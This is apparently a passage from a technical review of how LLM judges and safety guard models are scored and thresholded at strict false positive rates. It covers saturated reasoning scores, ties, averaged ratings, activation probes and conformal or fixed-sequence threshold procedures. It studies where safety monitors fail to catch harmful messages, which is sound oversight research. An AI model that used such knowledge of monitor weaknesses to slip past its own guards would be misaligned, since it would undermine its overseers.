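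Operators whose provider hides token probabilities from reasoning models have to use stated confidence after reasoning instead. If their models behave like QwQ-32B, they lose little by this, since stated confidence gave 15.5% and token probabilities after reasoning gave 16.8%. They lose more by not being able to use the token probabilities of a direct answer, which gave 30.6%.

The prompt may have put stated confidence at a disadvantage. One of its sample outputs paired the verdict "Unsafe" with a confidence of 15. A model that is only 15% sure a text is unsafe should call it safe, so the example could have confused the model about what the number meant.

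### Ties or confident errors

Stated confidence had zero recall on five test sets without reasoning and on four with it. Ties are the most likely reason for most of these zeros. On XSTest without reasoning, the token-based score caught 74 of the 78 harmful replies with at most three false alarms, so the model could distinguish harmful from harmless replies almost perfectly. The stated score caught none, although its rank correlation with the token-based score was 0.77. If four of the 368 harmless replies in XSTest tied at the highest stated value, no threshold would be usable. On Aegis, where the published rates imply 127 harmless prompts, two would be enough.

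On OpenAI's moderation data, the token-based score after reasoning caught 6.7% of the harmful prompts, while the much coarser stated score caught 29.0%. Unless saturation also produced large ties in the token-based score, ties can't explain its poor result, and some harmless prompts must have had higher token-based scores than most of the harmful ones.

The Llama model trained for safety provides another way to separate the two causes. If a judge's verdict is treated as a score with only two values, its AUC is

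$$\text{AUC}_{\text{verdict}} = \frac{1 + \text{recall} - \text{FPR}}{2}$$

with both rates taken at the default threshold. On HarmBench, the model with reasoning had a recall of 89.0% and an FPR of 44.1%, so the verdict alone has an AUC of 0.725. The full token-based score had an AUC of only 0.710. Ties could not have brought it below 0.725 if the software counted them as half, as most does. Among replies with the same verdict, harmless ones must have outscored harmful ones more often than the reverse. On XSTest, the two values were 0.898 and 0.894, so the score added nothing to the verdict there. Without reasoning, the AUC was 0.879 on HarmBench and 0.973 on XSTest.

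Ties probably contributed on HarmBench too. The model with reasoning caught none of the 273 harmful replies at 1% FPR and only one at both 3% and 5%. Choosing at random among the replies it had flagged would have caught about 28 at 5% FPR. Either a large tie just below the top scores or a group of harmless replies with the highest scores would produce this flat pattern. Determining how much each contributed would require the individual scores.

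### Averaging the two modes

Chegini and colleagues' most successful remedy was to run the judge with and without reasoning and average the two token-based scores. On CovidQA, QwQ-32B's average score had a recall of 79.2% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 70.6% with reasoning alone and 26.6% without reasoning.

This works because scores after reasoning are so extreme. In this invented example, reasoning flags messages A and B and clears message C:

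| Message | Score after reasoning | Direct score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.999 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.999 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.48 |

When the scores after reasoning are close to 0 or 1, averaging them with the direct scores ranks every message that reasoning flags above every message that it clears. The direct scores then decide the order within each group. This ranking is close to ideal if reasoning raises few false alarms, as on CovidQA. But a strict threshold will almost never catch a harmful message that reasoning has cleared.

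Chegini and colleagues report that averaging consistently matched or beat the better single mode in their hallucination tests, but this didn't hold for safety. For the five ordinary models, averaging always beat reasoning alone on safety. Compared with direct answers, however, it raised average recall at 1% FPR by only 0.1 to 1.3 points for three models and lowered it for the other two, from 21.7% to 20.0% for Llama 3 1B and from 36.1% to 33.0% for Qwen2.5 32B. An operator would have to run reasoning on every message for almost no benefit over direct answers.

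### Asking for certainty

The other remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least a given percentage certain. Chegini and colleagues tried required certainty levels from 60% to 99% with QwQ-32B and K2-Think. With reasoning, a 90% requirement raised recall at 1% FPR on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. Results without reasoning changed less and remained better overall.

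The instruction may work by making the model reason about whether the evidence is strong enough. The model may then clear borderline harmless messages that its reasoning would otherwise have led it to flag. But the stated percentage is not a false positive rate, so the operator still has to set the threshold on labelled data. The best percentage could also differ between datasets, so the operator should choose it using different messages from those used to measure recall.

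### How far to trust the numbers

Several of the test sets are small. At 1% FPR, XSTest and HarmBench allow three false alarms each, Aegis allows one, and most of the hallucination sets allow five. Results can be unstable. On XSTest, QwQ-32B with reasoning caught 20 of the 78 harmful replies at 1% FPR with the ordinary prompt. With the prompt that also asked for a confidence, the token-based score caught 57. Average recall over all nine sets was 8.1% with one prompt and 16.8% with the other. Reasoning lowered average recall with both prompts, but the size of the loss depends on the wording.

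The averages for hallucinations depend heavily on one dataset, HaluEval. Judging from the published numbers, it makes up about two-thirds of the cases, and reasoning did badly on it. If all six datasets counted equally, QwQ-32B's average recall at 1% FPR would be 28.8% with reasoning and 29.7% without. For the distilled DeepSeek-R1, it would be 30.2% and 30.0%. Lynx 8B would still do much worse with reasoning, at 22.7% against 32.5%. For the reasoning models, the evidence that reasoning hurts performance is therefore much stronger for safety than for hallucinations.

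A few wrong labels can also greatly reduce measured recall at 1% FPR. Without reasoning, the distilled DeepSeek-R1 had a recall of 16.7% and an accuracy of only 69% on SafeRLHF, compared with a recall of 89.7% on XSTest. Either the SafeRLHF replies are much harder to judge, or many of the labels are wrong or follow a different definition of harm. Label errors could also explain some of the drift toward certainty. If a harmful message is labelled harmless, a judge that becomes sure of the harm while reasoning is correct, but the test counts its verdict as a confident false positive.

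The labels of the WildGuardTest replies look especially doubtful. The published rates imply that about 44% of the replies were labeled unsafe, the same share as for the prompts. Yet QwQ-32B with reasoning flagged 87.7% of the unsafe prompts and only 33.8% of the unsafe replies. The replies may have been given the labels of their prompts, so that a refusal of a harmful request counted as unsafe. The results for Lynx 70B also appear to contain a copying error, because its FinanceBench figures are identical to those of Lynx 8B except for the accuracy with reasoning. Neither problem changes the overall direction of the results, since the safety-trained Llama model also lost recall on the other eight safety sets.

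The researchers' treatment of ties seems sound. The recalls of exactly zero for stated confidence indicate that they used only thresholds that exist. If they had drawn straight lines between the points of the ROC curve, these recalls would almost always have been above zero.

A bigger limitation is that all the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. Current frontier models probably make fewer errors at the default threshold, and the CovidQA results suggest that reasoning does less harm when there are few such errors. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 may therefore not lose as much recall as QwQ-32B did.

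### Guard models from 2026

The closest follow-up supports the finding, but its design is confounded. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained LeanGuard, a guard model with 395 million parameters that reads the whole text at once and outputs a probability without generating text. At 1% FPR, its recall was 44.8%, compared with 10.1% for a reasoning guard. These values are close to the 40.0% and 13.8% of the safety-trained Llama model. However, both studies used the GuardReasoner training data and many of the same test sets, so they are not independent.

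LeanGuard and the reasoning guard also have different architectures, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference in recall. Na trained two versions of the same 1.24-billion-parameter Llama model, one to reason and one to give only the label. Their F1 scores were almost identical, at 81.35 and 81.42. Comparing their recall at 1% FPR would have isolated the effect of reasoning, but Na does not report it.

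Na also doubts that reasoning changes a guard's verdict. When the reasoning guard generated new reasoning for the same inputs, a majority vote over the runs changed the verdict on only 5.08% of the inputs. A simple classifier applied to the guard's internal activations gave a confidence of about 67% that the input was harmful, both early in the reasoning and at the end. Na concludes that the guard reaches its verdict first and then generates reasoning to justify it.

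This may be consistent with the drift toward certainty, because the two studies measured different things. Chegini and colleagues followed the verdict probability on false positives, while Na's classifier estimated harm from activations. An average can also stay flat if some cases rise while others fall. For Llama 3 8B without safety training, reasoning did more than justify a decision, because it reversed 705 of 1,095 false alarms. A change in 5% of verdicts is small when measuring accuracy, but 5% is five times the false positive rate allowed by a 1% limit. If a fifth of the changes turned harmless messages into confident false alarms, they could account for most of the false positives allowed.

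Some direct guards have much better reported results on narrower tests. *COGNIT-Guard*, which answers without reasoning, missed 6 of 369 violations that were not in its training data, a recall of 98.4%, and wrongly flagged 1 of 238 harmless cases. The untrained model it was compared with wrongly flagged 85 of those harmless cases. Training on the right kind of examples can evidently matter far more than the choice of score. But there was no reasoning version of the guard for comparison, and the test is too small to confirm an FPR below 1%.

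General-purpose models can also have low false positive rates on ordinary prompts. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) found that GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 benign prompts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 1.4%, so 1,000 prompts were too few to establish that the rate was below 1%.

Leong also describes a failure that affects only reasoning judges. With an output limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid score for any of 100 prompts, because hidden reasoning used up the limit. The software then recorded a default score. If that default is low, the judge never raises a false alarm and seems perfect to anyone who looks only at the false positive rate. With o3, half of the benign prompts got a valid score at a limit of 46 tokens, but harmful prompts with an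 added attack string needed 117. A limit between the two would therefore lose more scores among the messages the operator most wants to catch, though harmfulness may not be the reason, because the prompts also differed in length. An operator should count missing scores separately, not as low scores.

Much of the other work on guard models uses measures that can't answer the question. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for judging the prompts, reasoning and answers of reasoning models, computes false positive rates from each guard's own verdicts, so each guard is measured at a different point on its ROC curve. *RealGuard* (2026) compares guards mainly by F1. Its guard reasons in internal vectors instead of text, so measuring its recall at a 1% false positive rate would help show whether the overconfidence comes from the written words or from any extra computation before the verdict.

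*TWGuard* (2026), a guard adapted to a local language setting, reports from field experience that false positives substantially degrade the user experience and raise maintenance costs. The guard outputs only a label, so its developers, like Chegini and colleagues, had to compute a score from the probability of the first verdict token.

*FlexGuard* (2026) instead outputs a risk score from 0 to 100, so that operators can choose a threshold for the strictness they want. In its tests, existing guards performed substantially worse when the required strictness changed, even with a threshold tuned for each level. A stricter policy changes which messages count as harmful, and moving the threshold can't fix a score that ranks messages according to a different policy. Many messages may also tie at the top of a scale with 101 possible values, so an operator would still need to check how many harmless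 messages share the highest scores.

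## Benchmarks of judges that rate and compare answers

A judge that grades answers usually writes one whole number, such as 4 out of 5, so many answers get the same rating. An operator who can read the token probabilities has a finer option, which is to average all the possible ratings and weight each one by its probability. With *p(s)* for the probability of rating *s*,

$$\text{score} = \sum_s s\,p(s)$$

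Suppose a judge rates two answers from 1 to 5 with these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Written rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4 | 4.20 |
| B | 35% | 55% | 10% | 4 | 3.75 |

The written ratings tie, but a threshold of 4.0 on the average would accept A and reject B. (Averaging over the digits of a stated confidence breaks ties in the same way.) But an answer with equal chances of a 1 and a 5 has the same average rating as one that is certain to get a 3. An operator who cares only about the top of the scale could use the probability of a 5 as the score instead.

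Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) made early use of the method in *G-EVAL*, a system for grading summaries and chatbot replies. They had noticed that one number, often 3 on a 1–5 scale, dominated the ratings, and that models wrote whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time, so they sampled 20 ratings per text and averaged them, which allows 81 different scores. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, averaging raised the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. Averaging lowered GPT-4's result on Kendall's tau, another measure of rank correlation, from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu, Iter and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because the unaveraged ratings contain many ties.

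*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) still averages over the number tokens when GPT-4o rates, from 0 to 100, how well replies adhere to human values.

### How much the average recovers from ties

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) is the most thorough comparison. It tested GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two benchmarks of paired answers, where people had marked one answer in each pair as better. RewardBench has 2,985 such pairs. From MT-Bench, the study used the 1,132 pairs on which the human raters were unanimous. The judges rated each answer alone, rated both in one prompt, or picked the better one. A judge got one point for preferring the answer people had marked as better and half a point for a tie.

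The average beat the most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons across the four judges, the three formats and five test sets, with and without reasoning. The table shows results on RewardBench when the judges rated each answer alone, without reasoning.

| Judge | Scale | Pairs tied on the most likely rating | Accuracy of the average on those pairs | Overall accuracy, most likely rating | Overall accuracy, average |
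|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1–9 | 17% | 72% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1–99 | 20% | 73% | 81.7% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1–9 | 35% | 69% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1–99 | 24% | 70% | 72.0% | 79.3% |

Breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the gain on the 1–9 scale. With GPT-4o, 17% of pairs were tied and earned half a point each. The average got 72% of these pairs right, which adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points.

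A finer scale was no substitute for averaging the ratings. With 99 possible ratings instead of nine, GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied slightly more often. Llama's tied less often, but its accuracy did not improve. This fits the models' tendency to write round numbers. Operators who need whole numbers can round the average. On the 1–99 scale, rounded averages tied in only 3% of pairs for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama, with accuracies of 86.5% and 78.5%.

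Wang and colleagues also tried a risk-averse average, which lowers an answer's score if the judge gives some probability to much worse ratings. It raised accuracy slightly, to 88.4% for GPT-4o and 79.9% for Llama on the 1–9 scale. This method might matter more at a strict threshold, where accepting even one bad answer is a serious problem, but they did not test that.

Rounding too early also loses information when a judge picks the better of two answers. Judges often favor whichever answer comes first, so evaluators commonly run both orders. When Llama reasoned and could answer "tie", combining its two verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders before taking a verdict gave 73.1%.

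### Ratings after reasoning

Reasoning made the ratings more concentrated. On RewardBench, with ratings rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution over ratings averaged 0.039 after reasoning and 0.103 without it. After reasoning, the average rating was often nearly the same as the most likely one, so using the average helped less.

Leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used averaged ratings. For Llama on RewardBench, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.3% with the average rating and from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most likely rating. Reasoning similarly reduced recall in guard models, although the accuracy measure here covers the whole scale.

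The result depends on the format, because the smaller judges often needed the reasoning when they had to pick the better answer directly. Without it, the accuracy of Prometheus 2, a model trained as a judge, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. The judges also wrote only one brief explanation per case, and averaging over several might restore some of the spread. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

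### Checking the judge's reasoning

When token probabilities are saturated, the written reasoning may still show which verdicts are doubtful. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, had GPT-4.1 mini check summaries and claims against source texts and return its verdicts in JSON, a structured data format. The verdict had a probability above 0.999 in 99.4–100% of cases. VERDI ignores that number and measures three things in the judge's written analysis:

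- the share of reasoning steps that support the final verdict
- the share of individual claims on the majority side
- the share of quoted text that really appears in the source

A logistic regression combines these with simpler features, such as the length of the analysis and the number of hedging words. The table shows the AUC for telling the judge's right verdicts from its wrong ones.

| Test set | Token probability | VERDI |
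|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.371 | 0.717 |
| FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia) | 0.523 | 0.737 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.511 | 0.910 |

VERDI needs no extra model calls, but it does need labelled verdicts to train its regression (500 to 1,681 per test set here) and a judge that writes out its analysis. The token probability had no such training, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair. A regression trained on the same labels could have learned to reverse the token probability. On SummEval, reversing it would raise its AUC to 0.629. For the open model Qwen3.5-27B on the same set, reversal would give an AUC of 0.675, higher than VERDI's 0.637. On FEVER and SciFact, GPT-4.1 mini's token probabilities were close to useless with or without reversal.

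Agreement between a judge's steps and its verdict is also an imperfect sign that the verdict is correct. In an example from the paper, a judge checks three claims about a job applicant against a résumé. It confirms two, finds no support for the third and answers "no", which is right because one false claim is enough for a "no". VERDI gives this verdict only moderate confidence, since two of the three steps were favorable. Wrong verdicts that agree with most of the steps are a worse problem for a strict threshold. In 59% of the judge's errors on FEVER, at least 80% of the steps agreed with the wrong verdict.

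Qi and colleagues suggest using the score to choose which verdicts humans review. With GPT-5.4 mini on three in-house checks from Indeed, their employer, reviewing 17–23% of verdicts caught 71–88% of the errors. Their figures imply that about 7–15% of the correct verdicts also went to review. That false positive rate may be acceptable for a review team, but it is far above 1%.

### Reading the judge's internal activations

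A judge's internal activations are another source of information. Gulati and Wunder had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve mathematics problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH set, then judge their own solutions. They compared the probability of "yes, this is correct" with the score from a probe trained on activations from the same judging prompt. They used each score to select the 5% of answers that looked worst.

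They report the share of all errors in that 5%, from which one can work out the false positive rate. If a share π of answers is wrong and the selected fraction *m* contains a share *R* of the errors, then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{m - \pi R}{1 - \pi}$$

| Model and test set | Errors found, probe | FPR, probe | Errors found, token probability | FPR, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 48.7% | 2.2% | 26.3% | 3.6% |
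| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 40.2% | 1.9% | 30.8% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 22.7% | 1.1% | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 25.4% | 0.4% | 20.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 17.0% | 0.6% | 15.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 10.1% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 2.1% |

These rates are much closer to a strict limit than those in most studies of judges. The probe found more errors with fewer false alarms in every row of the table. On MATH, its false positive rates were below 1%, so its recall at 1% FPR must be at least as high as the table shows. But at a 10% review budget, only four of the six differences in recall were statistically clear.

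The study also shows that saturation does not always produce large ties. Between 68% and 96% of the token probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1, yet the largest group of answers with exactly equal scores contained between 17 and 173 of the roughly 1,300 to 4,900 answers. At the 5% cutoff, no tie included more than two answers. Keeping only the 20 most likely tokens, as some commercial interfaces do, changed the AUC by less than 0.0001. The probe's advantage therefore came from better ranking.

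The probe requires access to the model's activations and thousands of labelled answers from the same model and task, while the token probability requires no labels. When Gulati and Wunder trained the probe on one test set and used it on the other, its AUC was 0.04 to 0.27 lower than that of a probe trained on the set it was used on. It then did worse than the token probability in five of six cases. The two test sets also differed in numerical precision and maximum answer length, so the change of problems may not be the only cause.

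### Probabilities below the recorded range

Some judges give one verdict so much of the probability that the software doesn't record the probability of the other. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, tested judges that decide whether an AI agent should store a proposed memory, based on whether earlier conversations support it. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from the 100 most likely tokens. For 84–99% of Gemma 4 31B's scores, the losing verdict was not among those 100.

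Liu and Zhao then recovered the exact probabilities for 120 of these Gemma verdicts. The losing verdict's median probability was one in ten billion, and its highest was about four in a billion. The exact values changed none of the 120 decisions, so they attribute the near-binary scores to the model and not to the software. However, they checked only whether the decisions changed. The recovered probabilities still differed, and a threshold among them might have separated some good memories from bad ones. Using such a threshold would require reading the probabilities of the whole vocabulary for every case, which is practical mainly for people who run the model themselves.

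Liu and Zhao decided that the scores from Gemma and Llama 3.3 70B could not support a tuned threshold, so they used the more likely verdict. Qwen3-30B gave more graded scores, so they tuned its threshold to reject at most 10% of valid memories. A false positive here is a valid memory that the judge rejects. The results below are for 391 labelled memories, 78 of them unsupported.

| Judge and prompt | Unsupported memories rejected (recall) | Valid memories rejected (FPR) |
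|---|---|---|
| Qwen, overall verdict | 19.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen, check of each detail | 23.1% | 9.3% |
| Gemma, overall verdict | 23.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma, check of each detail | 41.0% | 6.1% |

Gemma did better than Qwen with both prompts, although Qwen's scores were finer-grained. However, the operator can't easily lower Gemma's false positive rate to 1%. Nothing suggests that Qwen would be useful at that rate, since it caught less than a quarter of the unsupported memories even with a false positive rate above 9%.

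Changes in prompt wording can also shift scores substantially. When Liu and Zhao asked the judges to check four additional true statements, Gemma's acceptance of valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6%. Qwen's fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%, but its median logit gap dropped by 7.7, so a strict threshold set with the old prompt could have given very different results with the new one.

### How many runs a rating judge needs

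One or two runs are often enough for a reproducible rating. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges grade 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each, at a temperature of 0.7. Nine judges reached 0.80 with a single run on a standard coefficient of reproducibility, which is 1 when repeated ratings are identical. The other three reached 0.80 with two runs.

Ratings near a threshold may still be unstable. The published variance implies that a typical judge's scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points across runs. Averaging three runs reduces this to 25 points, and reducing it to 10 would take about 19 runs. Averaging also can't correct a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient, and the judges' average scores ranged from 189 points below those of human graders to 30 points above.

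*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with simulated ratings. Agreement between runs of one judge was 0.93, but the reliability of the scores was only 0.74 when differences between prompts and models counted as error. Spreading the calls over several prompts and models improved reliability much more than repeating one prompt.

Averages over a whole benchmark vary less between runs than individual verdicts do. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning the Arena-Hard judge unchanged moved the total score by about one point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts. Even these averages can be too noisy to compare models with similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, ran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 items per task and found that the uncertainty was similar to the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

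A judge's rating of the same item can vary a lot between runs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), a judge scored 312 computer-generated tables three times each and gave only 68.6% of them the same score every time. The largest difference between a table's scores was 25 points. Comparisons of two answers are also stable in some cases and unstable in others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, about 30% of the questions got the same verdict in all 50 runs, but majority votes needed 11 runs on average and 15 for the most variable questions.

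An operator can therefore save money by repeating only the cases close to the threshold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ran the decision model Jev five times on graded chemistry answers. About 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, and in every such case the average probability was within 0.1 of the 0.50 threshold. At a threshold near 1, the logit gap would be a better guide to which cases to repeat than a fixed distance in probability. Liu and Zhao found that Qwen's gap typically moved by 0.2 to 0.5 between identical runs, even though they read it directly from the token probabilities. The operator should apply the same rule for repeats when setting the threshold, because repeating some cases changes their scores.

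None of these studies measured how many runs a judge needs at a 1% false positive rate. That number depends on how many acceptable or harmless cases score just below the threshold, which a reproducibility coefficient for the whole scale doesn't show.

### Pairwise accuracy and absolute thresholds

Pairwise accuracy shows how often a judge prefers the better of two answers to the same question. A threshold has to work across questions, which is harder. Suppose a judge rates four answers like this:

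| Question | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 8 |
| Hard | 6 | 5 |

Suppose a judge rates two answers to an easy question and two to a hard one, and gives the better answer the higher rating both times. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%. Suppose also that both better answers are acceptable and both worse ones are not. If the worse answer to the easy question is rated 8 and the better answer to the hard question is rated no higher, any threshold that excludes the first also excludes the second. The effect of a question's difficulty or style on the ratings cancels out when two answers to the same question are compared, but not when one threshold is applied to all questions.

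The labels in these benchmarks are relative too, so the answers in a pair may both be acceptable or both be unacceptable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the judges gave both answers more than 9 points out of 10 on average. The two ratings differed by 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, but the judges still usually named a winner. High accuracy on such pairs would be weak evidence that a judge catches rare, serious failures, and low accuracy wouldn't prove that it misses them.

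Correlations with human ratings hide similar problems. Sunkavalli's 12 judges all had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, despite the 219-point spread in strictness. At a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed with the human graders but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges. Correcting its average with 100 human-graded essays reduced this to 10%, but raised the share of essays that it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%. Moving the threshold can fix a constant error in strictness, but not the disagreements about individual essays, which left 26% of decisions wrong after the correction.

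A threshold can also become outdated when the provider updates the model. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the average score for the same essays fell by 133 points. Grading a fixed set of 20 essays with the old and new versions would have detected four of the five version changes in the study at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

In one format of Wang and colleagues' experiment, the judges rated every answer separately. Anyone with those ratings could pool them across questions and count, without new model calls, how many of the 2,985 worse answers on RewardBench score above each threshold. A 1% limit would allow at most 29 to do so. The share above a threshold would be a false positive rate only for questions where the worse answer is clearly unacceptable, so those pairs would need separate labels first.

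## Procedures for setting thresholds with an error guarantee

The simplest way to set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate (FPR) is to take the lowest one that flags at most 1% of the messages that people have labelled harmless. As the example with 300 harmless messages showed, this naive rule gives a true FPR above 1% more often than not. With 1,000 messages and no ties, this still happens 58% of the time. Because the rule picks the lowest threshold that looks acceptable, a sample that happens to contain too few high-scoring harmless messages leads to a threshold that is too low.

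Conformal calibration keeps the average FPR within the limit by making the threshold slightly stricter. If the software flags only messages that score above the tenth-highest of 1,000 harmless ones, the expected FPR is at most 10/1,001, just under 1%. *ConformalGuard* (2026) compared this approach with other ways of setting thresholds for language models used as classifiers. At a target FPR of 1%, conformal calibration stayed within the target, while the alternatives missed it by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and with Claude their FPR was up to 3 points too high.

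A guarantee on the average FPR is still weak protection for an operator who sets one threshold and keeps it. With 1,000 harmless messages and no ties, the conformal threshold has a true FPR above 1% in 46% of cases. To be 95% sure that a particular threshold keeps the true FPR at or below 1%, the operator needs a confidence bound.

### Testing thresholds one at a time

Jung, Brahman and Choi brought such a procedure, fixed-sequence testing, to language model judges in 2025, as Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*. They limited a different error rate, but the steps are the same for the FPR:

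1. Before looking at the labelled data, list the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest.
2. At the strictest threshold, count the false alarms *k* among the *n* harmless messages and compute an upper confidence bound on the true FPR.
3. If the bound is within the limit, move to the next threshold and repeat.
4. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

The usual bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest rate at which *k* or fewer false alarms would still have a probability of at least δ:

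$$U = \max\{R : \Pr(\text{Binomial}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

With δ = 0.05, the true rate is below *U* with 95% confidence.

Suppose a guard model gives each message a harm score from 0 to 100, and the operator has 1,000 harmless and 200 harmful messages. The candidate thresholds are the whole numbers from 100 down to 0, and the limit is 1%.

| Threshold | Harmless messages flagged | Harmful messages flagged | Upper bound on FPR | Result |
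|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 99 | 1 | 20 | 0.47% | pass |
| 98, 97, 96 | 3 | 50 | 0.77% | pass |
| 95 | 33 | 160 | 4.4% | fail, stop |

The operator gets a threshold of 96 and a recall of 25%. The 140 messages that score 95 include 110 harmful ones, more than half of all the harmful messages, but also 30 harmless ones, and the procedure must flag all 140 or none. It could have allowed one more false alarm, because four in 1,000 give a bound of 0.91%. If a finer score ranked 60 of those 110 harmful messages above all but one of the 30 harmless ones, recall could rise to 55%. The guarantee is equally valid for coarse and fine scores, but a coarse score often lowers recall.

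*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows the same problem in a reasoning model that states its confidence. The achieved accuracy moves in steps as the target accuracy changes, which the paper attributes to the coarse confidence values the model states.

Testing many thresholds normally requires a stricter bound for each, because one of them may pass by luck. Stopping at the first failure removes the need for stricter bounds. The procedure can choose a threshold whose true FPR is over the limit only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the operator instead tested all 101 thresholds and picked the loosest that passed, each test would need δ = 0.05/101. A threshold with no false alarms would then have to be tested on 758 harmless messages to pass, up from about 300.

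### Which error rate the guarantee covers

Most papers on judges limit the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. Many call this the false discovery rate, but *Conformal Thinking* (2026) calls it the "false positive rate" and defines it as wrong answers divided by all answers given. For a guard model, the corresponding quantity is the share of flagged messages that are harmless, or one minus precision.

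The two rates can differ greatly. Suppose half the messages in a test set are harmful, and a threshold catches 40% of them, while 10% of the messages it flags are harmless. Its FPR is 0.4 × 0.1/0.9, or 4.4%. In the imagined service, where only one request in 1,000 is harmful, 99% of the requests flagged at the same threshold would be harmless. Unlike a guarantee on the FPR, a guarantee on the error rate among flagged messages therefore depends on how common harm is.

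Limiting the error among accepted verdicts also makes the strictest thresholds hard to test, because they accept so few cases. If the top score covers ten verdicts, all correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 26%, so with a 10% limit the procedure stops immediately and accepts nothing. A threshold needs at least 29 accepted verdicts, with no errors, to pass, so the operator should start the list at a threshold that will probably accept at least that many. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives the corresponding number as 44 for ten thresholds at 90% confidence, which matches the stricter test for each threshold. Stopping at the first failure would reduce it to 22.

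### SCOPE and pairwise judging

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets thresholds for judges that pick the better of two answers. The judge compares the answers in both orders, and the token-based score is calculated by averaging the two probabilities that answer A is better and converting the average to entropy. Entropy is highest at 50% and lowest at 0% and 100%. For example, if the judge gives A 95% when it comes first and 15% when it comes second, the average is 55%, so the verdict counts as uncertain.

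SCOPE chooses the loosest threshold at which the number of wrong accepted verdicts plus one, divided by the total number of accepted verdicts, is at most the target error rate. At a 10% target, ten accepted verdicts with no errors are enough, as are twenty with one error.

The researchers used 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks and split them in half 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The table shows average results at the 10% target. The last column is the share of wrong verdicts that SCOPE accepted, counting every wrong verdict as a negative case, and is calculated from the published averages.

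| Judge and benchmark | Cases judged | Error among them | Wrong verdicts accepted (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MT-Bench | 24.6% | 9.7% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MT-Bench | 54.3% | 9.8% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Chatbot Arena | 46.6% | 9.7% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, RewardBench | 98.3% | 9.8% | 91% |

SCOPE met its target on average for every judge and benchmark. But Qwen2.5 32B was wrong on only 10.6% of RewardBench without a threshold, so very few errors had to be removed to meet the target. A stricter target sharply reduces the share of cases judged. With a 5% target, Qwen2.5 7B could judge only 1.8% of MT-Bench, and Llama 3.1 70B only 7.2%.

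Badshah and colleagues compared SCOPE with a rule that accepts every verdict whose token probability, measured with the answers in a single order, is above a fixed level. The rule's error on MT-Bench was 18–25%. They also tested a naive threshold, which gave Qwen2.5 7B an error of 11.6% while accepting only 10.2% of cases. SCOPE accepted a larger share, which must come from its better score, because its rule is stricter than the naive one and could not accept more cases with the same score. The judges' stated confidence would have been of little use, because its AUC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was between 0.45 and 0.50.

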